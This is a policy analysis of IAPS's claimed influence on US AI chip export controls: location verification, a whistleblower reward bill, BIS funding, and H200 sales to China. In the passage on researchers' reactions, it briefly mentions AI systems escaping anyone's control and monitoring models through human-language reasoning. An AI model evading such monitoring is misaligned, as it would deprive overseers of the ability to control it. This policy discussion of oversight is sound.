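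| Chip registry | A trial database at BIS | Nothing | Absent |
| Rewards for informants | A BIS programme funded from penalties | Nothing | Absent |
| Nvidia's H20 chip | Export controls | Nothing on which chips China may buy | Absent |
| Cloud companies with Chinese customers | Reporting rules | Nothing | Absent |

IAPS wanted the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with industry on hardware features that could help enforce export controls. It wanted the feasibility study to cover "delay-based location verification", the method in Brass and Aarne's paper. The White House said that Commerce, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council should "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute".

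Both texts call for investigation, whereas Cotton's bill would have required location checks. The plan's stated purpose, to ensure that chips "are not in countries of concern", also fits the anti-smuggling check that Brass and Aarne favoured, though anyone worried about smuggling might have worded it that way. The plan doesn't mention timing or a registry, the details that would have been the clearest signs of IAPS's influence.

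The plan matches IAPS's advice more closely on intelligence. IAPS argued that BIS couldn't stop smuggling alone, and wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to map smuggling networks and weak points in chip distribution. Under the plan, Commerce would lead a new effort with intelligence officials to track where chips are being diverted. It would then check on more buyers in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no export control officer. The plan left out a task force that IAPS had proposed with the Justice, State and Homeland Security departments. IAPS has claimed credit for the passage on location but not for the one on intelligence.

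The plan matches IAPS's advice less closely on research priorities. IAPS recommended five areas: hardware security, the safety of AI agents and their interactions with one another, cybersecurity for models, better evaluations, and the study of how models learn and reason. The plan concentrates on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control, and robustness against deliberate attacks. These overlap with IAPS's proposals, which included research centres on "explainability" and "adversarial resilience", but the plan's research programme doesn't mention AI agents. Both documents aim to put their priorities into the government's next national strategy for AI research, as any organisation with views on research funding would.

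The White House also called for new controls on components of chipmaking machines, a subject IAPS had not raised in its submission.

### Others who wanted the same things

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made a more detailed proposal on chip location. It objected to an exemption that let most foreign firms buy up to 1,700 chips as powerful as the H100 without a licence. A smuggler who set up 60 shell companies could buy about 102,000 chips, as many as in the largest data centres then under construction. IFP wanted BIS to lower the limit sharply in countries suspected of smuggling, and to let firms there buy up to the old limit only if the chips had geolocation or similar safeguards.

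IFP also wanted controls on the H20, a fund to reward informants and more money for BIS. So at least two think tanks sent the White House several of IAPS's main chip proposals. The two are not fully independent, since Tao Burga, the former IAPS fellow, also worked at IFP. IFP did not propose sharing intelligence with BIS, so the passage on that is a better place to look for IAPS's influence. But many other organisations also wrote about export controls, which American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* counts among five themes with significant overlap between submissions.

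IFP's submission is much closer to the plan on research than IAPS's is. It proposed a "grand challenge" on interpretability, possibly run through defence agencies, and argued that the military can't quickly adopt AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The plan gives much the same reason and assigns the work to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). IFP also wanted the Defense Department to build a highly secure data centre, and the plan includes standards for such centres. CNAS's submission, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), asked for research on robustness and reliability too. If one submission shaped the plan's research passage, IFP's is the most likely of these three.

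Congress may have been a more direct source for the location passage. The location bills of May 2025 came after IAPS's comments but before the plan, and White House staff who followed chip policy almost certainly knew about them. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reports that two of the legislators behind the bills welcomed the plan's recommendation.

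The administration also had its own reasons to like the idea. Janet Egan of CNAS describes a shift from restricting American AI technology abroad to promoting it, with exports to allies at the centre of the plan (*Noteworthy*, 2025). Location checks suit that policy, since IAPS had told the White House that they would allow more exports to riskier markets such as the Middle East, and IFP had said something similar. IAPP's analysis also found that the White House went further on export controls than the organisations' comments did, which suggests that officials weren't just adopting what the organisations asked for.

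### Praise, complaints and a panel

IAPS published its researchers' reactions within days, under the heading "A Very Promising Start". Aarne welcomed the location passage and noted that he and Brass had written "the first full report on the idea" the year before. He thought "exploration" could already mean trying the method on Nvidia's chips in high-risk countries, which would let Jensen Huang prove that no smuggling was happening. He added that better information would achieve little unless Congress gave BIS the staff and money to act on it.

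Aarne's main complaint was that the White House hadn't decided what China could buy. The administration had just reversed its position on the H20, on the grounds that Chinese companies should build on American technology. Yet the plan mostly applied that goal to allies, and called for denying advanced chips to adversaries. Aarne took this as a sign of disagreement inside the administration. He argued that selling to Chinese AI companies would help them win customers around the world without doing much to slow Huawei.

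Wildeford wanted more urgency. Citing the Financial Times, he wrote that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China while officials were drafting the plan. That would be about 20,000 chips at $50,000 each, the price in the 2024 order of 2,400 chips, or fewer if newer models cost more.

The three executive orders covered only the parts of the plan that promote American AI, and Marron asked what would make agencies act on security when the government was cutting their budgets and staff. Other researchers said the plan demanded too little openness from American AI developers. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien thought that by treating AI as a race with China, the White House had underrated the danger to both countries of AI systems outside anyone's control. They suggested that the two governments might agree to keep models reasoning in human language, so that people could monitor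 them. This advice was the least likely to please the administration, and it suggests that IAPS hadn't simply adopted the White House's priorities, though it used some of the same vocabulary.

IAPS held an online panel on 24 July, the day after the plan's release. According to IAPS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the panel covered the plan's main provisions, its gaps and the difficulty of carrying it out. Marron spoke alongside Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, Joshua Geltzer of the law firm WilmerHale and Tanya Das of the Bipartisan Policy Center.

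### From "explore" to action

Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, which would have been by July 2026 at the latest, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. But the plan set no deadline for either of its measures against chip smuggling and didn't require agencies to publish results, so outsiders have little basis for measuring progress.

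Within five months of the plan, Nvidia was developing location software, which was expected to appear first on Blackwell chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* notes that the software could answer calls from both the White House and Congress, and that the Justice Department had brought cases over alleged attempts to smuggle more than $160 million of Nvidia chips. The White House's call was one sentence in an advisory plan, and was probably the mildest of these pressures. Such checks became part of enforcement only with Nvidia's announcement of November 2026, on the eve of Huang's testimony.

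Congress didn't consider the technical question settled. Huizenga's amendment of June 2026 would have required Commerce to begin with another study, almost a year after the White House told the department to explore location checks.

The licence requirements that BIS added for South-East Asian countries in November 2026 serve the plan's aim of stopping diversion, but they differ from the intelligence work and inspections that the plan describes. The H200 agreement of December 2025, which covered sales to China itself, moved the administration away from the plan's language about denying chips to adversaries.

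### Is "reflected" a fair word?

IAPS's first claim was stronger than the one in its annual review. *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, which IAPS published soon after the plan came out, states that the plan "incorporates several priorities that IAPS recommended in its RFI response and other research", and lists six areas. Some of these are hard to check, such as secure data centres, which IAPS says it had "talked a lot about privately", with a public report on the way. The list also includes a centre where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI threats, but the March submission had proposed a different scheme, for AI developers.

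By the end of the year IAPS had narrowed this claim to two subjects and replaced "incorporates" with "reflected". IAPS also said it "contributed" to the plan, which is true in the sense that it submitted comments, as did everyone else in the official collection. The verb "reflected" isn't unusual. IST (2025), which has its own project on enforcing chip controls, was "heartened" to see many of its key issues "reflected" in the administration's executive orders on AI.

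The plan followed IAPS's advice more closely on location verification than on research priorities. IAPS had published a full report on location verification and asked the government to investigate it, and the White House then told agencies to do so. In July, O'Brien welcomed the plan's research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, but asked officials to add work on how AI agents interact, which IAPS had recommended in March.

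Showing that the White House included location verification because of IAPS would require evidence from inside the drafting process, since an official who got the idea from Cotton's bill or from IFP could have written the same text. In July, Wildeford said that IAPS looked forward to "continuing our work" with the administration, which hints at private contact, but he didn't say with whom or about what.

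## Strengthening enforcement: rewards for informants and BIS's resources

The White House's AI Action Plan omitted IAPS's proposal to reward informants, but Congress was already considering such rewards. On 10 April 2025, less than four weeks after IAPS sent its comments to the White House, two senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, under which BIS would pay informants out of the penalties it collects. This is the second bill for which IAPS claims some credit. The institute's review of 2025 describes it as "incorporating IAPS research" on a whistleblower programme at BIS.

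### A small agency and a large trade

BIS had a budget of $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, which had to pay for the controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools as well as for efforts to keep Western technology out of Russia. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, compares this to the price of two F-35 fighter jets. The same budget would have bought fewer than 8,000 of the 100,000 H100s in the Memphis data centre where xAI trained Grok 3, which were worth about $2.5 billion in total.

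Grunewald adds that BIS relies on outdated technology and has too few staff. When he wrote in June 2025, one export control officer handled investigations and inspections for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. This territory included six of the ten countries that IAPS had named in 2023 as likely transit points for smuggled chips.

BIS also lacks information about where chips end up. In the worst known failure, Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that contain a processor's circuits) from TSMC. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, an early 2026 guide to the bill, that was enough for more than a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. The violation came to light only because TechInsights, an independent research firm, took a Huawei chip apart and recognised TSMC's work. By the time TSMC reported it to the US authorities, millions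 of chips had gone to China.

### More money and better software

Grunewald and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, wrote a blog post called "Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers", which IAPS summarizes as a call for Congress to increase the bureau's funding.

Congress increased BIS's funding by 23 per cent for the 2026 fiscal year, and BIS plans to hire more agents with the money. If the percentage applies to the whole 2025 budget, the new total is about $235 million. The White House has requested $450 million for 2027, nearly double that amount.

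These increases match IAPS's advice, but they are weak evidence of its influence. The White House and the Institute for Progress also wanted more money for BIS, as would almost anyone who wants stricter enforcement.

IAPS has also looked at whether software could save staff time. Before BIS can decide on a licence, somebody has to work out which code on the Commerce Control List fits the product. In the brief "Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification", Maxwell Roberts of IAPS assesses whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do this. IAPS says automating the task could speed up licensing and give BIS experience of building its own AI tools. The brief recommends a pilot programme to test the models in a more realistic environment.

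A useful pilot would have to report the kinds of mistakes a model makes as well as the share of codes it gets right, because some mistakes matter far more than others. An exporter loses time if the model wrongly marks an ordinary component as controlled, but a controlled chip could leave the country without a licence if the model misses it. Even a very accurate classifier would help mainly with honest exporters, since a smuggler can lie about the buyer while giving the correct product code.

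### The SEC's reward programme

Grunewald proposes paying people in the trade for tips, because they sometimes know which shipments BIS should investigate. A larger budget or faster paperwork would not give BIS that information.

His model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. One of its best-known successes was a case against Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, which had used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Insiders reported this to the SEC, and in 2016 Merrill admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million. Two years later the SEC gave three anonymous informants a total of $83 million, a fifth of the settlement.

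Grunewald wants BIS to make a similar offer to employees of American exporters, server makers and distributors, and to people who work for resellers and data centres in the countries that chips pass through. Someone in a warehouse or a sales office may notice that a customer's servers never reach the customer's data centre. That person now risks their career by reporting this and usually has nothing to gain.

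The rewards could be very large, because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and several of the reported smuggling deals exceeded $100 million. TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion over the Huawei chips. IAPS calculates that whoever discovered that violation could have earned $300 million, the top of a range that starts at $100 million.

IAPS cites the Singapore arrests of early 2025, which followed an anonymous tip, as evidence that insiders will talk. However, the informant came forward without the American reward, so the example does not show that paying informants is necessary. The case for paying rests on the people who kept quiet, and nobody knows how many there are.

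The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) already runs a reward programme for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged informants to use it. But FinCEN can pay only if the Treasury or the Justice Department acts on the report, so a civil penalty from BIS alone doesn't qualify. Informants get nothing for reporting an export violation with no clear link to money laundering or sanctions. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) makes the same point, though its publisher, whistleblower.law, is a law firm that represents informants and so has an interest in the issue.

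### What the Act would do

Congress has produced four versions of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the first in the U.S. Senate in 2025. Tom Kean, a Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives late that year. The Senate passed a revised version in May 2026, and a month later Kean offered another as an amendment to the defence bill.

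Under the Act, any individual could report, including foreigners, alone or with others, except federal employees doing their jobs and people on US sanctions lists. The information must be volunteered, new to the Commerce Department, and based on the informant's own knowledge or analysis. An analyst's findings from taking a chip apart could qualify, unlike a forwarded newspaper article.

Commerce would open a secure website for reports within 120 days. Informants could stay anonymous and could report through a lawyer, but Commerce could require their names before paying them. It would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to open a formal investigation if it was.

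Awards to informants would total 10 to 30 per cent of the fine that Commerce actually collects. Commerce would set the percentage according to how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

The Act bars awards to certain company officers, compliance staff and outside accountants who learned of a violation through their work. They can still qualify if 120 days have passed since they told the company, if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if reporting was necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". That last exception suits securities fraud much better than smuggling, where the harm is to national security. A compliance officer who sees a suspicious shipment leaving for China may have to choose between reporting it immediately and waiting four months to stay eligible for an award.

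An employer could not fire, demote, threaten or harass someone for reporting. An employee who won a lawsuit would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs. Kean's versions would also protect people who have complained only inside the company and forbid employers to obstruct contact with Commerce.

The versions differ most on money and deadlines.

| Provision | Senate, April 2025 | House, late 2025 | Senate, as passed in May 2026 | Kean amendment, June 2026 |
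|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of awards | Optional | Required | Optional | Required |
| Smallest fine that earns an award | None set | Over $1 million | None set | Over $1 million |
| Time to finish an investigation | 180 days, unless complex | A "reasonable" time | A "reasonable" time | A "reasonable" time |
| First update to the informant | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Within 60 days |
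| Later updates | Every 30 days | Every 180 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days |
| Information given under penalty of perjury | Not required | Not required | Required for an award | Not required |
| Money the fund keeps at year's end | None set | At least $100 million | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

The optional payment is a serious weakness in the Senate's text. The 10 per cent minimum applies only if Commerce decides to make an award, so an informant could risk their career, be proved right and still receive nothing. The House wording is much better suited to persuading a nervous employee to come forward, although it offers no reward in small cases.

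Congress also loosened the deadlines. Grunewald argued in 2025 that an insider won't come forward if the reward might take a decade, and that slow handling had weakened other reward programmes. The first Senate bill addressed this problem with a 180-day limit and monthly updates, but no later version has a fixed limit. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* incorrectly described the bill as still providing for updates every 30 days, as the 2025 version did.

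### A fine of $100 million

Suppose an American distributor knowingly sells $50 million of servers, containing perhaps 1,000 chips, to a front company for a Chinese buyer. One of its employees reports the sale. BIS imposes the maximum fine, twice the transaction's value, and the distributor pays the full $100 million.

The employee could receive between $10 million and $30 million. If the award were a fifth of the fine, as in the Merrill case, it would be $20 million. If two people had reported jointly, the Senate's text would split the award equally, while the House's would let Commerce decide. If the distributor went bankrupt after paying only $30 million, the range would fall to between $3 million and $9 million, because the percentage applies to money collected.

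The whole $100 million would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. After a $20 million award, $80 million would remain, equal to about a third of BIS's 2026 budget. Commerce could spend that money on running the reward programme and, after paying all outstanding awards, on other export enforcement. Under the Senate's text, any money left at the end of the year would go to the Treasury, except what was set aside for awards still owed. Under Kean's versions, the fund would keep everything left, because its balance would be below $100 million.

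IAPS expects the programme to pay for itself without new appropriations. The maximum penalty in one of the $100 million smuggling cases would have exceeded BIS's 2025 budget, but typical penalties are much smaller. IAPS's figures since 2011 show an annual median of $29 million, with a low of $2.4 million and a high of over $1 billion.

Starting the programme would be harder than IAPS suggests. Grunewald argued that BIS's existing penalties would allow it to establish itself within a year or two. But every version of the Act puts a fine into the fund only if an informant's report prompted the case or was essential to it, so ordinary penalties would still go elsewhere. Congress could pass the Act without a new appropriation, but until Commerce collects its first fine from such a case, BIS would have to build the website, review every report within 60 days and investigate the credible ones out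 of its own budget. The Act would also require BIS to pay for publicising the programme from its ordinary funds.

### Does paying informants work?

By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to informants. Since awards are 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty, Grunewald calculates that informants contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. The later brief gives more than $6 billion "over the past decade", possibly because it covers a shorter period. Some of those penalties might have been imposed without the informants' help.

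There is less evidence that the programme prevents wrongdoing. Grunewald cites research suggesting that it has reduced fraud in financial reports, discouraged insider trading and led companies to improve their compliance, but he says these effects are understudied.

The biggest doubt about copying the programme is whether BIS can penalise the people who break the rules. Many smugglers appear to be small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS may need a foreign government's help to penalise them, and some couldn't pay a large fine anyway. If BIS collects no fine, informants get no reward and have little reason to report. The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, so people abroad are willing to report to an American agency, but this doesn't show that the agency can collect fines from shell companies.

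Grunewald calls this the most notable objection, and replies that many relevant companies are either American or have a lot to lose in the United States. Examples include TSMC and Supermicro, a Californian server maker that the short-seller Hindenburg Research accused of supplying a distributor in Russia despite sanctions. Short-sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so that accusation needs independent support.

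The reply is sound but limited, because it means that the programme would work best against large companies and worst against the small resellers and shell companies that, on IAPS's own estimate, carried most of the smuggled chips in 2024. Grunewald notes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew about a violation. He doesn't spell out that an informant at a large company could supply that evidence from internal emails. Neither a location check nor an inspection would provide it.

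Companies have also worried that such programmes invite false or exaggerated reports. The SEC makes informants swear under penalty of perjury that their information is true, and bans people who file frivolous reports. The Act would let Commerce ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, and the Senate added the perjury rule in its final version. A dishonest competitor could still waste a company's time with a false report, but would be taking a legal risk.

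Employees might also go to BIS without first telling their employer. In the 2021 fiscal year, three-quarters of the SEC's informants had tried internal channels first, but the SEC encourages this by rewarding people who raise concerns inside their company. The Act has no such incentive for ordinary employees, and it directs Commerce to consider how timely a report was, which could encourage them to go straight to BIS.

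A company that staged a violation so that an accomplice could collect the reward would lose money, because a $10 million fine would earn the accomplice at most $3 million. Staging a violation would be profitable only if somebody else paid the fine, for example if an employee led an unsuspecting employer into a violation. Grunewald knew of no case of this in other successful programmes.

The remaining objection is that BIS already has more work than it can handle. IAPS answers that insiders would bring better leads, with documents and context, and that the 2026 budget increase will provide more agents. Better leads would help investigators choose their cases. But BIS would have to read the bad reports to find the good ones, and the 60-day deadline would apply from the start, before the fund had any money. The case for rewards therefore depends partly on the case for a bigger budget.

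Grunewald also discussed letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty, as they can under the False Claims Act when someone defrauds the government. Such suits brought in about 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in 2022. Private suits against violators would take less of BIS's time, but a Florida judge ruled the False Claims Act suits unconstitutional in 2024, and the government's appeal was still pending when Grunewald wrote. Congress left the idea out of the Act.

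### The changes IAPS wanted

IAPS called the bill "well-designed" but asked for several changes, the most important of which concerned the fund. Grunewald, who wrote the brief, wanted the money to go only to awards and the programme's core work, because BIS would have a reason to pursue unfair penalties if it could spend the proceeds on enforcement in general. The Senate's final text and Kean's amendment both still let Commerce spend the surplus on other enforcement.

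His smaller requests had little more success. He wanted the fund to receive criminal penalties from Justice Department cases, but both later texts cover only fines that Commerce collects in its own cases. He suggested that the exceptions for compliance staff should exclude people who obtained information by committing a crime, but neither text excludes them. He also wanted the fund to pay for awards first, then programme costs, then other enforcement. Both texts put awards ahead of other enforcement but don't make clear where programme costs rank.

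The Senate's final text does match one of Grunewald's requests, which was to change "pending" awards to "outstanding" in one clause so that it agreed with a later one. Kean's amendment keeps "pending". A Senate lawyer might have read the brief, or might just have noticed that the bill already used "outstanding" a few lines later.

### Through the Senate, but not into the package

Rounds and Warner's bill spent more than a year in the Senate Banking Committee. On 20 May 2026 the Senate took it out of the committee, replaced the text with Rounds's revised version and passed it. According to Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, it passed by unanimous consent, which a single objection would have stopped. No senator cared enough to block the bill, but that is weaker evidence of support than a recorded vote of 100 to 0.

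The House companion bill's co-sponsors include John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025), from Rep. Tom Kean's office. The Foreign Affairs Committee reported the bill on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which lists no later vote by the full House.

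On 18 June Kean instead offered the whole programme as an amendment to the defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, with 180 days to set it up rather than 120. This was only a request for the House to consider it. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that in November party leaders wanted three chip measures in the package, none of them the reward programme, and the agreement reported on 4 December covered those three.

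Negotiators could still have added it to the final text. Otherwise the House would have to pass the Senate's bill before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors have to start again. Its failure would be surprising, since it had met the least resistance of the chip bills. In November, supporters of the bills on tracking and sales could point to the scandal over Nvidia, while this bill's supporters perhaps had no news story as useful.

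### IAPS's part in the bill

The timing gives IAPS a weaker claim to influence here than for location verification. Grunewald's full case for a reward programme appeared on 16 June 2025, two months after Rounds and Warner introduced their bill, and it argues for their proposal. IAPS's comments to the White House came only 27 days before the bill, which left little time for them to have prompted it, though IAPS may have advised Senate staff privately.

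The details don't suggest that IAPS was the source either. The 10 to 30 per cent range for rewards and the fund fed by penalties both come from the SEC's programme, which anyone in Congress could have copied. The Institute for Progress had also asked the White House for a fund to reward informants, in the same month as IAPS did.

Other organisations supported the idea after the bill, so their support can't explain where the bill came from. IAPS's brief names CNAS, American Compass and the 2025 report of the US-China Commission, which advises Congress. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* recommends secure channels for reporting violations, more money for BIS and mandatory location checks. These endorsements aren't wholly independent of IAPS, since American Compass cites Grunewald and Fist's smuggling paper, which CNAS published.

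If IAPS's published work influenced any of the drafting, it more likely influenced the House bill of late 2025. That bill came five months after Grunewald's article and added a finding that rewards may encourage "stronger self-policing and internal compliance by firms". Grunewald had reported a similar effect at the SEC. But this is a common argument for such programmes, and the bill also dropped the firm deadline for investigations, although Grunewald had stressed the need for speed.

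The sponsors' public remarks don't settle the matter. In the statements Mangalorean quotes, Rounds and Warner talk about smuggling, AI and national security but don't credit any think tank. Rounds's office also cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, but in that account it didn't say who wrote the reports.

IAPS can show that it recommended the programme before the senators introduced their bill, and that it then defended the programme publicly in detail. The word "incorporating" implies more than that. On the public record, the bill incorporates the SEC's programme, which IAPS also recommended as a model.

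## What China may buy: H200 chips and chipmaking equipment

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, whose export to China had been banned, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. IAPS opposed the change. In 2026 it published one analysis arguing that BIS couldn't enforce the conditions on these sales, and another estimating how much the sales would add to China's computing power. Meanwhile, Congress was working on bills about the chips and the machines that make them.

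### The rule of January 2026

BIS had normally refused applications to sell such chips to China, under a "presumption of denial". BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), released on 13 January and in force two days later, introduced case-by-case review for chips below two limits. A chip's total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, must be under 21,000, and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data to and from memory, under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify for this review.

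To get a licence to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia must tell BIS how many H200s it has shipped to customers in the United States since the model's launch, and show that total exports of the model to China and Macau won't exceed half that number. It must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American users. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers, list any remote users from China and seven other countries or territories, and confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons user will have access. BIS can refuse the licence even if Nvidia meets all these requirements.

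Before the chips leave for China, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The official purpose is to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. Testing also makes the 25 per cent charge possible, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and Nvidia has to import them into the United States for the test. Trump imposed the charge separately, a day after BIS's rule, as a tariff on imports of these chips intended for customers outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) suggests that collecting the money when the chips enter the country may get around constitutional limits on taxing exports.

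Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, defended the policy in its announcement, saying sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's Jensen Huang had long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

### How 890,000 chips become a 250 per cent increase

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* starts its forecast with the volume cap, which it puts at about 890,000 chips. Buying that many would raise China's total processing power more than 250 per cent above its projected 2026 level.

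CNAS had published the same 890,000 in January, with its workings. It started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. CNAS took about two million of these to be H200s, judging by the date that model went on sale. AMD's sales of the MI325X added the computing power of another 97,000. CNAS then assumed that American customers had bought 85 per cent of the total, and halved the result:

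(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000

The 85 per cent figure is the US share of AI supercomputing capacity outside China in early 2025, so it is only a rough guide to who bought H200s. If the US share were 75 per cent, the cap would be about 790,000. The estimate of two million H200s affects the cap more, because the cap is almost proportional to it.

For comparison, Huawei could make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, according to CNAS's average of two forecasts. The think tank IFP, whose figures IAPS uses elsewhere, gives a wide range for a year of Chinese production.

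| Estimate of a year's Chinese production | In H200-equivalents | Increase from 890,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, low | 227,400 | 391 per cent |
| CNAS | 390,000 | 228 per cent |
| IFP, high | 606,400 | 147 per cent |

An increase of more than 250 per cent implies a baseline of at most 356,000 H200-equivalents, which is within IFP's range but slightly below CNAS's figure. That baseline is close to one year's production, but Chinese companies also own chips from earlier years, including about a million slowed-down H20s that Nvidia shipped in 2024. The total computing power available to them would therefore grow by less than 250 per cent.

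IAPS expects an even bigger gain for running models than for training them, because how fast a model runs often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. The H200 reads its memory quickly. IFP explains that it has the same processor as the H100 but six stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of five, and that the memory is a more advanced type.

IAPS uses DeepSeek as an example of what this would mean for one company. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would match Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, as it stood in March 2026. With 100,000, it could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports. The comparison gives a good sense of scale, but in IAPS's most dramatic case DeepSeek gets the entire export cap, leaving nothing for Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance.

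IAPS's earlier memo, *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, is less careful about quantity. It cites CNAS's estimate, rounded to 900,000 chips, but then warns that BIS is giving China "millions" of chips. CNAS's estimate reaches 2.3 million H200-equivalents only if BIS also allows H100s and every other chip below the rule's limits. The memo also projects that the cap will initially grow by 150,000 chips a quarter, based on Nvidia's production in 2024. CNAS, using more recent evidence, expects little growth because American customers had switched to newer chips by early 2025.

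### Conditions that BIS can't check

The memo is subtitled "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement". IAPS considers the rule's requirements sound in themselves but objects that BIS mostly has to trust statements from people who want the sale to go through.

BIS can't see TSMC's order book, so it can't easily tell whether chips for China are using capacity that American customers need. An American company with a late order might complain, but it would have to connect the delay to exports. CNAS thinks exporters can't credibly promise that their sales to China won't take capacity from American customers. TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which has roughly 60 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had sold out for all of 2026.

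CSIS's *Export Controls* disputes that H200 exports necessarily leave American buyers worse off, and objects to the government directing a private company's commercial decisions. The two positions are compatible if Nvidia sells chips it has already made, since selling them doesn't delay anyone else's order. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) therefore examines new production for China separately, and estimates that the rule could allow up to a million exports.

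Checking what happens inside China is harder still. IAPS gives four reasons across its two analyses:

- **Moving the chips.** A buyer can quietly pass them to another company, and the American exporter may never find out.
- **Renting them out.** The exporter has to rely on a Chinese cloud company to screen its customers and turn away the prohibited ones.
- **Copying the results.** The rule restricts who may receive the weights of a model trained on the chips, meaning the numbers that make up the finished model. BIS is unlikely to detect someone sending those over a network in China.
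- **Punishing a breach.** The H200 has no kill switch, and a threat to stop future sales means little to a company that has already bought all the chips it needs.

China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages the armed forces to use commercial technology, makes the first three problems worse. IAPS points to dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS cites a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won more than one AI contract from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. A military user could therefore benefit from an H200 by buying a product from the company that owns it.

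CNAS suggests location verification as a partial remedy. It could reveal that a chip had been moved to a military site, but not that an officer was logging in to a commercial data centre. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached much the same conclusion about the rule as IAPS, arguing that no policy could allow these chips to be sold freely to China and also be enforceable and protect national security.

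The argument about leverage is the weakest of the four. IAPS imagined one company buying hundreds of thousands of chips at once, but BIS can approve smaller purchases. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists no approval for more than about 75,000 chips. A company that hopes to have another purchase approved has some reason to follow the rules, or at least to avoid getting caught breaking them.

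IAPS also considered the revenue from the charge insignificant. It estimated that the charge would raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of $30,000 per chip for 900,000 chips, and compared this with federal tax revenue of about $5.23 trillion in 2025. It thought the charge might not survive a legal challenge, but that Nvidia and AMD were unlikely to bring one because they benefit from the arrangement.

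### What happened to the chips

Companies applied to export 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. That is almost exactly the number that CNAS and IAPS gave as the cap, and BIS approved it within about four months of issuing the rule.

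AMD's share of the approvals is surprisingly large. Mathur lists three approvals for AMD of about 75,000 chips each, or 225,000 in total, but by CNAS's figures AMD could export the equivalent of only about 41,000 H200s. If all the approved chips were MI325Xs, either AMD had sold many more of them to Americans than CNAS thought, or BIS had approved more exports than its own cap allowed.

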